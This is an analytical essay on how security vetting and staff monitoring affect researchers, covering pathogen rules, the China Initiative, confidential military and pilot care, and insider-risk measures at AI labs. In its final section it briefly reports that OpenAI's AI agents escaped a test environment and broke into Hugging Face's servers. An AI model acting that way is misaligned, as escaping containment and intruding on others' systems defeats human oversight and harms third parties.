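In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to offices in the United States, and five of the 22 people infected died. Congress responded with two laws on "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that pose the greatest threat. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) describes the laws' requirements. Everyone who wanted access to these agents had to pass a federal security risk assessment, which excluded people with serious criminal convictions, users of illegal drugs, nationals of certain countries and several other groups. Laboratories had to register, secure their stocks, and follow strict rules when sending samples to each other.

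The vetting turned away very few people. The National Academies counted 192 rejections among 31,349 applications, or 0.6 per cent, and officials later overturned 22 denials on appeal. These figures don't count people who never applied. At public consultations, many researchers misunderstood the rule that bars anyone "committed to any mental institution". The rule did not apply to voluntary treatment or hospital stays, and a diagnosis of bipolar disorder or depression did not disqualify anyone. Scientists feared the rule even though it was gentler than the clearance guidelines, which treat even a voluntary hospital stay as a concern.

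Dias and colleagues (2010) compared papers and funding for research on two select agents, the anthrax bacterium and the Ebola virus, before and after 2002, with *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, an unregulated bacterium, as a control. According to Morse's summary, the number of papers on the regulated organisms rose markedly, but funding rose faster, so each million dollars produced fewer papers. The table's last column is calculated from the other two.

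| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium (regulated) | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus (regulated) | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Papers on *Klebsiella* also became more expensive, so general trends explain some of the rise. If the regulated organisms would otherwise have followed the same trend, the extra increase is about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola. Those figures are still too high to be the cost of the rules alone. Morse points out that Dias and colleagues did not allow for changes in the kind of research, such as more animal experiments in high-security laboratories. The publisher ABC-CLIO cites an official estimate that federal spending on bioterrorism grew twentyfold between 1999 and 2004. A field that receives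 so much money so quickly has to spend a lot of it on buildings and equipment before any papers appear.

Morse has a stake in the question because he worked for the agency that runs much of the select-agent programme and had co-chaired the committee behind its first version. His objections are nonetheless sound, and Dias and colleagues acknowledged that their cost data were weak.

Collaboration held up better than many scientists had predicted. More institutions joined the field after the laws passed, and military laboratories collaborated more on research with live pathogens. New scientists also entered the field, although many did not stay. International collaboration declined for anthrax but not for Ebola. Most of the researchers Dias and colleagues interviewed thought collaboration had increased, but they found it slower and more tedious because of restrictions on transferring organisms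 and entering laboratories. New funding probably attracted partners who would not otherwise have joined, so collaboration could have grown even if the rules discouraged it.

Researchers complained more often about materials and paperwork than about vetting. In a survey from 2004 and 2005, just over 20 per cent said the regulations were affecting their ability to collaborate, and about 40 per cent had spent research money on security upgrades. A 2006 study found that their main complaints were cost, bureaucracy, counting samples and barriers to international work. In a later survey, 93.4 per cent agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and respondents rated the personal risk assessment as the most effective part of the rules. That survey probably missed people who had left the field because of the rules, and more than one prominent scientist had publicly announced that they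 would leave.

Restrictions on materials can delay a scientist who has already won approval. Wilkie, in *Today's World*, describes Nancy Connell, who had $3 million from the Defense Department to study how people respond to anthrax infection but waited nearly three years for the strain she needed.

### The reliability programme that scientists resisted

In 2008 the FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a long-serving researcher at an Army laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters. That conclusion strengthened the case for checking people after they were hired, and some officials wanted a national personnel reliability programme for everyone with access to select agents, like the one for nuclear-weapons staff. Such programmes can include psychological evaluations, polygraphs, drug tests, credit checks and continuing monitoring.

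The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, opposed the idea in its 2009 report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*. The board argued that there was little evidence that these assessments could identify a dangerous insider. It also thought that rules designed for nuclear material were a poor fit for pathogens. Pathogens are hard to inventory because a thief needs only a few cells to grow a large stock, and most of the agents can be found in nature. Almost all the research was unclassified, and much of it took place in universities that were used to sharing materials with foreign colleagues.

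NSABB feared that the most talented young researchers, who had other options, would choose fields with fewer rules. It also worried that heavy vetting could isolate pathogen researchers from other scientists and so increase the insider risk. Both were predictions rather than findings. The field grew after extra vetting was introduced in the years following 2001, which suggests that not all extra vetting drives scientists away, but that assessment was much lighter than a full reliability programme. The National Academies found no clear evidence that intrusive screening changes how successful applicants later behave.

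Its committee also rejected adding credit checks to the initial assessment, partly because students often have large loans and foreign scientists may have no US credit history. It thought sudden wealth or reckless spending would be more informative once someone was in the job.

The government settled on a compromise. In response to a 2010 executive order, it designated 13 agents as Tier 1 and applied the strictest controls to them. People who work with these agents undergo an additional suitability check before getting access and continuing assessment afterwards, and their laboratories must hold yearly briefings on insider threats. Researchers could compare collaboration on Tier 1 agents with collaboration on other select agents before and after the change. Even this comparison would not isolate the effect of vetting, because Tier 1 laboratories also had to add physical barriers and alarms.

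It is unclear how much the rules improved safety. Laboratories submitted 727 reports of thefts, losses or releases between 2004 and 2010, none of which was a theft. The only confirmed loss was a sample that went missing in transit, and the FBI concluded that it had been destroyed at a shipping facility. The rules may have deterred thieves, but thefts could have been just as rare without the rules.

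### Fear among scientists with ties to China

The scrutiny of researchers with links to China relied on investigations rather than routine checks. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat economic espionage, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, began investigating grant holders' foreign ties. Many of the academic cases concerned whether scientists had accurately reported their links to Chinese institutions on grant applications, and those who had not could face criminal charges.

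*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 150 academic scientists were openly investigated under the initiative and some two dozen of them were charged. The most famous was Gang Chen, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. After his arrest in January 2021, his laboratory closed and his research group dispersed. Prosecutors dropped every charge a year later. The Justice Department stopped using the initiative's name in early 2022, but critics doubted that its practices had changed much.

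Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 scientists of Chinese origin at US universities between December 2021 and March 2022:

- 72 per cent did not feel safe as academic researchers.
- 65 per cent were worried about collaborating with China.
- 61 per cent had thought about leaving the United States.
- 45 per cent of those who had held federal grants now wanted to avoid applying for them.
- 89 per cent wanted to contribute to US leadership in science and technology.

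Among the 445 who intended to avoid federal grants, 84 per cent feared legal liability for mistakes on forms, and 66 per cent worried that their Chinese collaborations would put them under suspicion. If they did not apply for a grant, they would not have to fill in the forms. Some clearance holders who are unsure whether to report a hospital visit also fear that an honest error could ruin them.

The percentages are probably too high for Chinese-origin scientists in general. The survey was not a random sample, and Xie and colleagues ran it for an organisation that scientists had founded in response to Chen's arrest. They warn that the choice of respondents, and respondents' wish to give an approved answer, may have exaggerated the harm, though two similar surveys gave consistent results. The investigations were also only one source of fear. Of those asked why they felt unsafe, 67 per cent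 chose government investigations and 65 per cent chose anti-Asian hate and violence.

Many more Chinese-origin scientists in the United States have thought about leaving than have left. Using the affiliations on published papers, Xie and colleagues estimated how many moved back to China each year. Annual returns by junior researchers had already reached four to five times their 2005–2010 level by 2018. By 2021 they were five to six times that level, except in the life sciences, where returns by junior researchers slowed. Experienced life scientists returned in greater numbers after 2019. China's investment in science had been attracting people home for years, so the investigations can explain at most the acceleration after 2018. The number who left remained very small compared with the number who stayed.

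### Did they publish less?

Publication records are better evidence than stated intentions. *The Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science*, a 2024 study by Jia, Roberts and colleagues, followed more than 113,000 US scientists from 2015 to 2021. It compared those who had worked with colleagues in China with those whose foreign collaborators were elsewhere. After the NIH investigations began, scientists with collaborators in China became less productive relative to the others, especially when the researchers took citations into account. Citation impact fell by about 10 per cent, according to a news report in Setopati. The decline was larger in fields that had received more NIH money and worked more with China, as we would expect if the investigations caused it.

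Ending partnerships probably caused some of the lost output directly. SCCEI's *What Is the Impact of U.S.-China Tensions on U.S. Science?*, a Stanford summary, describes interviews with scientists who were reluctant to start or continue work with Chinese partners and so lost access to talented researchers, laboratories and equipment. But collaboration did not collapse. Setopati reports that in 2021 US scientists still wrote more papers listed in PubMed, the medical research database, with colleagues in China than with those in any other country.

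In *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) also looked at funding. They matched 6,926 US scientists who had published at least three papers with Chinese colleagues between 2009 and 2013 with 13,685 similar scientists whose foreign collaborators were all from other countries. After 2018, the first group received 17.5 per cent less federal funding a year than would be expected from the trend in the second. The estimated loss in total funding was smaller, at 10.8 per cent, and narrowly missed statistical significance, so other funders may have made up part of the gap.

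Among these scientists, 92 per cent of those with Chinese collaborators were still publishing at the end of 2021, compared with 95 per cent of the others. The gap is small, but it means that scientists with Chinese collaborators were about 60 per cent more likely to stop. People of Asian descent made up 56 per cent of that group and 64 per cent of those who stopped.

Many of the others changed topic. Li and colleagues detected this by comparing the journals that scientists cited in new papers with those they had cited before. The shift began in 2019, before the pandemic, and appeared even in papers that scientists published before winning any new grant, so they were not simply changing topic to suit new funding. Scientists who moved further from their old subjects lost less funding on average, but the move did not protect Asian scientists, junior scientists or those in the most sensitive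 fields, such as nanotechnology and electronics. Papers on a new topic also tended to attract fewer citations.

Changing topic to avoid trouble is a chilling effect in the strict sense, because the old research was still legal. But some scientists may have moved because they saw a promising new subject. They would also have been more likely to win grants for it, so the apparent protection from changing topic could partly reflect who chose to move.

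### Separating the investigations from the wider conflict

Comparing scientists who had Chinese partners with those who had other foreign partners removes the effects of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a general shortage of grants. It doesn't remove the effects of the trade dispute, tighter visa rules or China's long border closure during the pandemic, all of which made work with China harder even for scientists unaware of the investigations. The pandemic is unlikely to explain everything, because the shift in topics came early. *Building a Wall Around Science* estimates that ethnically Chinese graduate students became 15 per cent less likely to attend a US doctoral programme between 2016 and 2019. That fall suggests how much the wider conflict may matter, because students choosing a university had no grants for NIH to investigate and part of the period came before 2018.

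The fall in federal funding has at least two possible causes. Scientists may have applied less often, as many in the survey said they wanted to. Reviewers may also have become less willing to fund them. *Geopolitics in the Evaluation of International Scientific Collaboration* (Furnas, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which US scientists and policymakers were less likely to support a research proposal when a key partner was in China than when the same partner was in Germany. Asian scientists in the United States showed the same preference. If reviewers behave this way in real competitions, a scientist with Chinese partners could lose funding without being investigated or feeling afraid.

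The published studies count only grants awarded, so they can't show whether these scientists won fewer grants because fear kept them from applying or because reviewers rejected more of their applications. The funding agencies hold records that could separate the two explanations. Fear would be the more likely cause if applications from these scientists fell after 2018 while their success rate held steady, and reviewers' decisions would be if they applied as often as before but won fewer grants.

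The government may still have been right to investigate. CSIS, a Washington think tank, points out that limiting China's access to US research may be desirable for security even if American science suffers. Publication counts can't measure whether secrets were kept, which was also true for anthrax. But the security benefit depends on catching or deterring people who pass on protected technology, and many of the academic cases were about incomplete forms. A scientist who avoids federal grants because of those cases also avoids the grants' disclosure rules, so the government then knows less about that person's foreign ties than before.

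## Which ways of monitoring staff do less harm?

Monitoring probably does less harm when employees can get treatment without their employer finding out, and when admitting a problem early has milder consequences for them than hiding it. People do use confidential care when an employer offers it, but whether more of them get help as a result is much less clear. Most of these measures also weaken security, because an employer that promises confidentiality learns less about its staff, and one that promises leniency gives up some of its power to punish.

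### Confidential alcohol treatment in the US Army

The US Army used to tell commanders about every patient in its ordinary programme for alcohol and drug problems, even those who sought treatment voluntarily, and put the commander on the treatment team. Enrolment stayed on the soldier's record, and the Army could dismiss someone who enrolled twice, according to Stars and Stripes' *Army tests anonymous treatment for alcohol abuse* (2009).

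In July 2009 the Army began a pilot that removed these consequences, first at three posts and later at six. The Institute of Medicine's *Substance Use Disorders in the U.S. Armed Forces* (2013) reports that soldiers could refer themselves without their commander knowing, provided they had not been involved in an alcohol-related incident. They faced no penalty for entering or failing treatment. The pilot excluded soldiers seeking help for drug use. Stars and Stripes reported that it also excluded aviators and did not guarantee secrecy to anyone judged a threat to themselves, others or the mission.

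In *Preliminary examination of the confidential alcohol treatment and education program* (2011), focus group participants said that confidentiality reduced the stigma of treatment and encouraged them to come forward. Many later told their commanders and colleagues themselves. The participants had already chosen the programme, so their accounts can't show how many would have sought help without it.

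Referral figures allow a rough comparison. *Access to Care for Substance Use Disorders*, a chapter of the same 2013 National Academies review, reports how people reached treatment in each service. The percentages are calculated from its counts.

| Service and year | Referred themselves | Referred by command | Share who referred themselves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army, 2010 | 3,401 | 10,968 | 24% |
| Air Force, 2010 | 736 | 4,644 | 14% |
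| Navy, 2010 | 625 | No separate figure | 14% of all patients |
| Marine Corps, 2011 | 354 | 2,463 | 13% |

The reviewers thought the Army's higher share was probably due to the pilot. That would be a large effect for a pilot running at no more than six posts, since the Army would have had about 1,600 fewer volunteers if only 14 per cent of its patients had referred themselves. The Army may already have had more volunteers than the other services, and each service counted differently. Total Army referrals rose only from 23,044 to 23,093 in the pilot's first full fiscal year, though these totals may not include confidential patients.

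In 2012 the Army postponed expanding the pilot because about 70 per cent of participants were dropping out. Les McFarling, who ran its substance-abuse programme, wanted the dropout rate to fall to 30 per cent first. That target was close to the ordinary programme's rate, as about 66 per cent of its alcohol patients had completed rehabilitation over the previous decade. Soldiers have a strong reason to finish treatment when their commanders are watching, and confidential care removes that pressure. But a soldier who leaves after three sessions may still be better off than one who never goes.

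The Army made confidential alcohol care a general policy in March 2019. DVIDS, a military news service, reports that the policy covers soldiers who have had no formal incident, are not abusing illegal drugs and pose no risk to themselves, others, the mission or national security. *Army Policies Evolve to Help Destigmatize Alcohol Abuse Treatment* (James, 2021) describes a further change in July 2020 that kept the legal authorities and the personnel system out of the process. Under the old rules, treatment records had gone into a personnel database.

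Commanders can still find out indirectly. In *Substance Use Disorder Clinical Care*, a set of slides for the Defense Health Agency, Olien (2024) explains that asking for help does not automatically lead to formal limits on a soldier's duties, but enrolling in treatment most likely will. A commander who sees those limits may guess the reason. Soldiers with security clearances generally must also report voluntary counselling for drinking to the security office, even if their commander never hears of it.

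### How much does the employer stop knowing?

Confidential care hides less from an employer than it first appears to, because many of the patients would otherwise have stayed away and kept their problem secret. Let *N* be the number of people who would seek help if the employer always found out, *C* the number who seek it when care is confidential, and *d* the share of confidential patients whose employer finds out anyway. The employer knows about at least as many people as before if

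*d* × *C* ≥ *N*

Suppose 100 soldiers on a base have a drinking problem, and ten would seek treatment under the old rules. If 25 seek it confidentially and half of them later agree to tell their commander, commanders know about 12 or 13 soldiers instead of ten, and 15 more are in treatment. If only 15 seek it, commanders know about seven or eight. When half the patients tell, the number seeking help must double for the employer to know about as many people as before.

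The figure of one half is only a clinic manager's estimate for one base in Washington state, quoted in *Pilot alcohol treatment program continues to evolve at JBLM* (Petrich, 2012). The patients who tell their commander may well be the ones who are recovering, while a commander would rather know about those who are not.

The pilot dealt with this partly through exceptions. In September 2011 it rewrote its consent form to explain, for example, that staff might contact the commander if a high-risk soldier stopped attending and didn't respond to messages. The manager of the base's substance-abuse programme told Petrich that only about 1 per cent of soldiers had refused to sign since then, and that repeat attendance was rising. This suggests that narrow, clearly stated exceptions needn't frighten off people who have already reached the clinic, but her estimate would not include any soldiers who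 stayed at home because of the exceptions.

### Telling commanders about mental-health care

For mental-health care in general, Defense Department rules presume that clinicians will not tell a patient's commander about the care. DVIDS's *Policy change allows Soldiers to seek voluntary alcohol-related behavioral healthcare* lists exceptions, including a risk of harm to the patient or others, an acute condition that interferes with duty, and inpatient care. Commanders therefore do not usually learn about routine counselling but still receive information about most emergencies.

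The Brandon Act, passed in 2021, is named after Brandon Caserta, a sailor who died by suicide in 2018. It lets service members ask a commander or supervisor for a mental-health evaluation at any time without giving a reason, and the supervisor must then refer them. Lobach and colleagues describe this as a way around the command involvement that has deterred people from seeking care. That goes a little too far. The Act makes it harder for a supervisor to block or question a request, but service members still have to tell a supervisor that they want an evaluation.

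Lobach and colleagues found almost no systematic research on whether the Act, or a 2023 policy allowing self-referral across the services, has led more people to seek care. Researchers on a project described in the University of Texas at Austin's *Understanding Alcohol Treatment Outcomes* are interviewing soldiers who recently completed voluntary or mandatory alcohol treatment. The interviews could show how the two kinds of treatment compare for patients, but they leave out soldiers who dropped out or never went.

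### Peer support for pilots

A pilot who won't talk to a medical examiner may talk to another pilot. In peer-support programmes, trained volunteers listen to colleagues in confidence, give practical advice and refer them to professionals if needed. Minoretti explains that the volunteers understand the job and its medical rules, and that well-designed programmes protect pilots from involuntary disclosure to managers or regulators. Such programmes also have set procedures for passing on serious cases. In the model from the first section, peer support reduces both the stigma of asking for help, *S*, and the perceived chance of a career penalty, *p*.

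Minoretti considers these programmes among the most promising ways to help pilots. The idea is sensible, because most of the US pilots Cross and colleagues interviewed distrusted their company's own services. But this doesn't show that more pilots get treatment. To show that, an airline would have to publish how many pilots contacted its programme, how many went on to see a clinician, and how both figures compared with the years before it began.

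Airlines lose little by supporting such a programme. They don't hear about most of the conversations, but few of the pilots would have confided in a manager instead. The greater risk is that a volunteer misjudges how ill a colleague is and doesn't report a dangerous condition. Volunteers therefore need a professional to consult and a clear rule for when to break confidence.

### The Germanwings crash

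Germanwings flight 9525 is the strongest case against confidentiality. On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot, Andreas Lubitz, locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board.

French accident investigators found that Lubitz had recovered from severe depression in 2009 and that his medical certificate would become invalid if the depression returned. When he became ill again, he consulted several doctors. Two weeks before the crash, one recommended treatment in a psychiatric hospital. Some had signed him off work, but he did not pass their notes to the airline, and none of the doctors alerted the airline or the aviation authority. German law allowed doctors to break confidentiality to prevent serious danger but gave them no clear guidance on when a risk was great enough.

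Medical confidentiality therefore hid a lethal danger from people who could have stopped it. The investigators also identified two reasons for Lubitz to stay silent: he probably feared losing his career, and he had no insurance to replace his income if he became unfit to fly. So the crash is evidence against both absolute confidentiality and rules that ruin a pilot who reports an illness. It can't show whether gentler rules would have changed Lubitz's behaviour, since he may have been psychotic.

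Requiring doctors to report every depressed pilot would affect far too many people. Minoretti cites estimates that between 1.9 and 12.6 per cent of pilots have major depression. Among 10,000 pilots, that is 190 to 1,260 people, almost none of whom would ever harm a passenger. Many would probably stop seeing doctors, and then nobody would be able to notice the rare dangerous case. A narrower duty, triggered by signs of serious danger rather than by a diagnosis, would deter fewer pilots from seeing doctors, but it would miss some cases because doctors are not good at predicting violence.

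The investigators recommended peer support and financial protection for pilots who lose their fitness to fly, as well as clearer rules on notification. In rules that took effect in February 2021, the European Union required airlines to assess pilots' psychological fitness before they start flying for the company and to give them access to a support programme. The rules also introduced random alcohol tests. The EU left the law on medical confidentiality to individual countries, so it did less to resolve the doctors' dilemma than to support pilots.

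The reforms have not removed the fear. In the French survey described earlier, from autumn 2022, over a third of the pilots who answered still did not want to tell their examiner about psychological symptoms, more than a year after the support rule took effect. There is no comparable survey from before the crash, so the fear could have been more common then. Pilots may also use peer support because they don't want to go to an examiner.

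Telling the employer about a problem does not guarantee safety either. The National Academies describe a soldier who enrolled himself in the Army's ordinary programme in January 2011, when its rules required staff to inform the commander. That July he was arrested for domestic violence, and in November he drove the wrong way down a motorway, killing himself and two other people. One case is weak evidence of how often notification works.

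### Leniency for people who report early

Employers can also protect staff who come forward with a problem. The employer still learns about the problem but gives up some of its power to punish them for it. In the model, this lowers *L*, the penalty for seeking help, below *K*, the penalty for being found out.

The US military has several rules that protect people who disclose alcohol or drug problems. Hsu, a psychiatrist writing for the Military Health System, explains that the Army's Limited Use Policy prevents prosecutors from using a soldier's protected disclosures about alcohol in military-justice proceedings. According to the Institute of Medicine, the Air Force's policy bars commanders from using someone's voluntary disclosure of a drinking or drug problem against them in personnel decisions. The Air Force policy doesn't cover people who come forward once they are under investigation,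 because otherwise anyone about to be caught could escape punishment by confessing.

The reviewers praised the Air Force for encouraging disclosure, but noted that its medical staff also had to tell commanders when they suspected a problem. So an airman who trusted the promise of leniency might still avoid a doctor. The French pilots' answers about protected careers suggest that a credible promise could have a large effect, though a real guarantee would have exceptions.

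Most US states have a more developed version for doctors, called a physician health programme, which arranges treatment for addiction or mental illness and then monitors the doctor for years, often with random drug tests. In many states, a doctor who joins voluntarily and complies can stay unknown to the licensing board while still being monitored independently. The programme reports doctors who refuse treatment or become a danger to patients.

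*Five year outcomes in a cohort study of physicians treated for substance use disorders in the United States* (McLellan, Skipper and colleagues, 2008) followed 802 doctors in 16 state programmes. After five years, 79 per cent were licensed and working, and 11 per cent had lost their licences. Among those who completed treatment, tests detected drug or alcohol misuse in 19 per cent. These are good results for addiction treatment, but the study had no comparison group, and doctors have more money and more to lose than most patients.

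It also doesn't show that confidentiality brought doctors in earlier. Many entered the programmes under pressure from a board, a hospital or colleagues, so the threat of losing a licence probably helped make the programmes work. The programmes can also abuse their power. North Carolina's state auditor found no abuse in that state's programme in 2014, but warned that doctors had no independent way to contest its assessments.

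### Supportive management

Confidentiality and leniency help people who already have a problem. Researchers at CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, have studied whether employers can make staff less likely to turn against them in the first place. They reason that people who feel valued and fairly treated are less likely to become disgruntled, and therefore less likely to commit theft or sabotage.

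Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) first examined three cases of deliberate harm by disgruntled insiders in *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*. They rated each insider's engagement with the job, connections with colleagues and perceived organisational support, meaning how far the person felt that the employer valued them and cared about their well-being. Perceived support was negative in all three cases, engagement in two and connections with colleagues in one. It is unsurprising that all three insiders felt unsupported, because the researchers had chosen cases of disgruntled insiders.

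They then surveyed members of a group of insider-threat professionals, one from each organisation. Respondents estimated how supported and fairly treated their colleagues felt, and how often computer-related theft and sabotage occurred. Of 25 responses, 23 were usable.

| Colleagues' attitude | Change in misconduct score for each extra point | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived organisational support | −1.04 | −2.71 to −0.41 |
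| Perceived fairness | −0.35 | −0.78 to −0.12 |

Both results are statistically significant. On five-point scales, organisations that scored one point higher on support scored about one point lower on misconduct. The intervals are wide, so the true link could be much weaker or stronger, and they overlap too much to show that support is more strongly linked to misconduct than fairness is.

The survey's design is a bigger problem than its size. Each respondent estimated both the mood and the misconduct, so someone who disliked their employer could have given it bad scores for everything. Misconduct may also make an employer less supportive, if managers respond to a theft by treating everyone as a suspect. Only 22 per cent of respondents answered every question, and the researchers used statistical estimates to fill the gaps. They warn that the findings don't generalise to other organisations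 or establish cause.

Moore and colleagues also built a simulation in which a firm of about 1,000 people has six insider incidents in 20 years, and half as many if it becomes much better at keeping staff satisfied. The six incidents come from about 150 disgruntled employees, each with a 0.2 per cent chance of attacking in a given year (150 × 0.002 × 20 = 6). The researchers chose plausible values for most of the inputs and assumed that satisfied staff don't attack, so the simulation illustrates their theory but can't test it.

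A later article from the same group, *Reducing insider risk through positive deterrence*, argues that the evidence is strong enough for employers to act now. It recommends fair pay, good supervision, flexible work and employee assistance alongside monitoring. It also suggests giving staff more control over their work to offset the dissatisfaction that monitoring causes, which fits Ravid and colleagues' finding that people dislike monitoring less when they have some say in it. These measures don't reduce the security information an employer collects and are worth having for other reasons, so the employer loses little if they don't prevent theft.

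The article encourages insider-risk teams to work closely with human resources, and it lists poor data-sharing between departments among the challenges they face. This advice needs care, because staff will avoid a counselling service if they believe it reports to the people looking for leakers. An insider-risk team can argue for better counselling, but it shouldn't run the service or see who uses it.

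### Notice, reasons and a right of appeal

Employees also have more reason to be honest if they will be heard before a mistaken or exaggerated report can end their career. In the clearance process, contractor staff can answer the written reasons for a proposed denial and ask for a hearing before an administrative judge, where they can call witnesses and question the government's. The hearings office's own review, which comes before any hearing, spares about one person in eleven from having to answer a faulty case.

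Moore and colleagues used a fairness scale that includes whether staff have a voice in decisions and can appeal against them, so their results slightly support the idea that such rights reduce misconduct. It is plausible that people with a right of appeal also admit more problems, but this is untested. Appeals can also be slow. The applicant with severe depression in Harvey's case won only after almost five years, and someone deciding whether to see a psychiatrist may be more discouraged by the wait than encouraged by the result.

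An employer reveals almost nothing by explaining an alert from a credit file, because the employee can get the same file. Explaining an alert from activity monitoring is riskier, because it may show a thief which behaviour the software detects or prompt them to destroy evidence. An employer can therefore reasonably delay notice while it investigates a suspected theft of files, but it has no such reason to delay telling someone about an unpaid debt. In either case, staff can lose access to their work before they have had a chance to reply, so a deadline for reviewing suspensions would probably reassure them more than another stage of appeal.

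## How would these costs fall on AI labs?

At AI labs, monitoring would probably do the most harm by making researchers less willing to disagree openly or work with outside experts. It should deter fewer people from seeing a therapist than a security clearance does, because US law restricts the medical questions a private employer may ask. But labs don't appear to publish criteria like the clearance guidelines or to offer an outside appeal, so an employee under suspicion has less protection than a clearance holder. Nobody seems to have measured these effects at a lab, so estimates have to rely on evidence from government, the military, medicine and academic science.

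### What the labs do now

Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have borrowed methods from the security world. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Financial Times reporting from November 2026. Anthropic told the newspaper that it has strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It has recruited from the US intelligence community for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. OpenAI has hired from the CIA, installed turnstiles and walled off parts of its offices with "tented spaces". Its head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI. Meta's Superintelligence Lab occupies a building that other Meta staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

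Job advertisements give a better idea of the daily work. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that Anthropic's internal risk investigators follow up technical alerts, assess whether outsiders are targeting employees and conduct "sensitive interviews". They search logs from software that flags unusual behaviour or sensitive data leaving the company, and Anthropic expects them to use its AI model, Claude, to work faster. OpenAI wants senior investigators with a US security clearance and at least eight years' experience, up from three in early 2024.

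Huxiu also gives figures from Revelio Labs, a recruitment-data company. Anthropic had recruited for 33 insider-risk positions in 2026 by late November, up from 14 in 2025, while OpenAI's count rose from 9 to 22. Some of the increase may reflect the companies' growth. The numbers are small, but one investigator with good software can monitor many people.

Nearly all of this is activity monitoring. Anthropic's "strict personnel vetting" could mean checks before hiring, after hiring or both. No lab appears to have announced automated searches of its employees' credit or criminal records. Some security specialists favor checks of this kind. The chief security officer of Verkada, a security company, recommends that firms whose work affects national security check applicants' finances and social media, use polygraphs where necessary and keep checking finances after hiring.

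### The threats behind the new measures

When Anthropic filed for its share offering, it warned investors about spies. It said that people using false identities had applied for jobs and that it expected more to do so. It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on employees after they join, as Constantin reports. Companies list even unlikely risks in these filings, so the warning about pressure doesn't show that it is common, but Anthropic says the false applications have already happened. Checks before hiring might stop false applicants, but they can't detect threats that begin two years after an employee joins.

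Prosecutors have also alleged thefts by insiders. In 2024 the Justice Department accused a Chinese national living in California of copying Google's AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly working with AI companies in China.

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI found a recording device plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The company made the discovery public in October. Federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national, and prosecutors charged him with trying to intercept conversations. The case has not yet gone to trial. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves).

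The evidence came from ordinary security work. Cameras showed the engineer near the room half a dozen times in September, though he had no authority to use it, and a camera that OpenAI installed after the discovery recorded him checking behind the television. He had also used an internal tool to ask about meeting rooms and calendars. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) adds that he had used a staff AI tool to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for a new AI venture. Searches of credit and criminal records would probably have missed all of this. A duty to report foreign contacts might have revealed his contact with the royal, but only if he had reported it honestly.

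*OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that security researchers concluded AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access. OpenAI could have tightened its own considerably. Five people familiar with the company told Reuters (in a report carried by AsiaOne) that it kept most of its code in a single repository, where anyone with access could read about projects unrelated to their own work. The repository's size may once have deterred thieves, but AI agents can now search it. OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the model weights, elsewhere under strict controls.

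### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026, the day after OpenAI found the recording device, that the company had fired three safety researchers: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026).

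Two of the three had helped investigate a serious accident that summer, in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had let two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine its internal records, and Korbak was their technical contact.

A week later, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They say that staff used to be free to raise concerns, disagree openly and consult independent experts, and argue that their own abrupt dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to do so. They write that everyone is "left guessing where the line is" if behaviour that was normal one month can get someone fired the next.

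The researchers and the company disagree about the reasons:

- Korbak says OpenAI told him, with nothing in writing, that he had lost his job because of how he communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR *was* his job.
- Balesni says the company told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety groups. He denies sharing any of its intellectual property.
- Wang says OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to the letter, she had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it and reported opening a sensitive message by accident within minutes.
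- OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), it added that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator.

OpenAI has not published the specific violations. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Outsiders can't judge who is right without the details, but an employer may have good reason to keep the details of a leak private. People who have just been fired also have an incentive to describe their conduct favourably.

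Even so, the dismissals could have a chilling effect whoever is right, because employees who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own contacts are safe. The fear is plausible, but the evidence for it comes from three people who had already left, and nobody has published a survey of the staff who stayed. The discovery of the recording device and the engineer's arrest came in the same fortnight, so even if a survey found more anxiety in mid-October, it would be hard to separate the causes.

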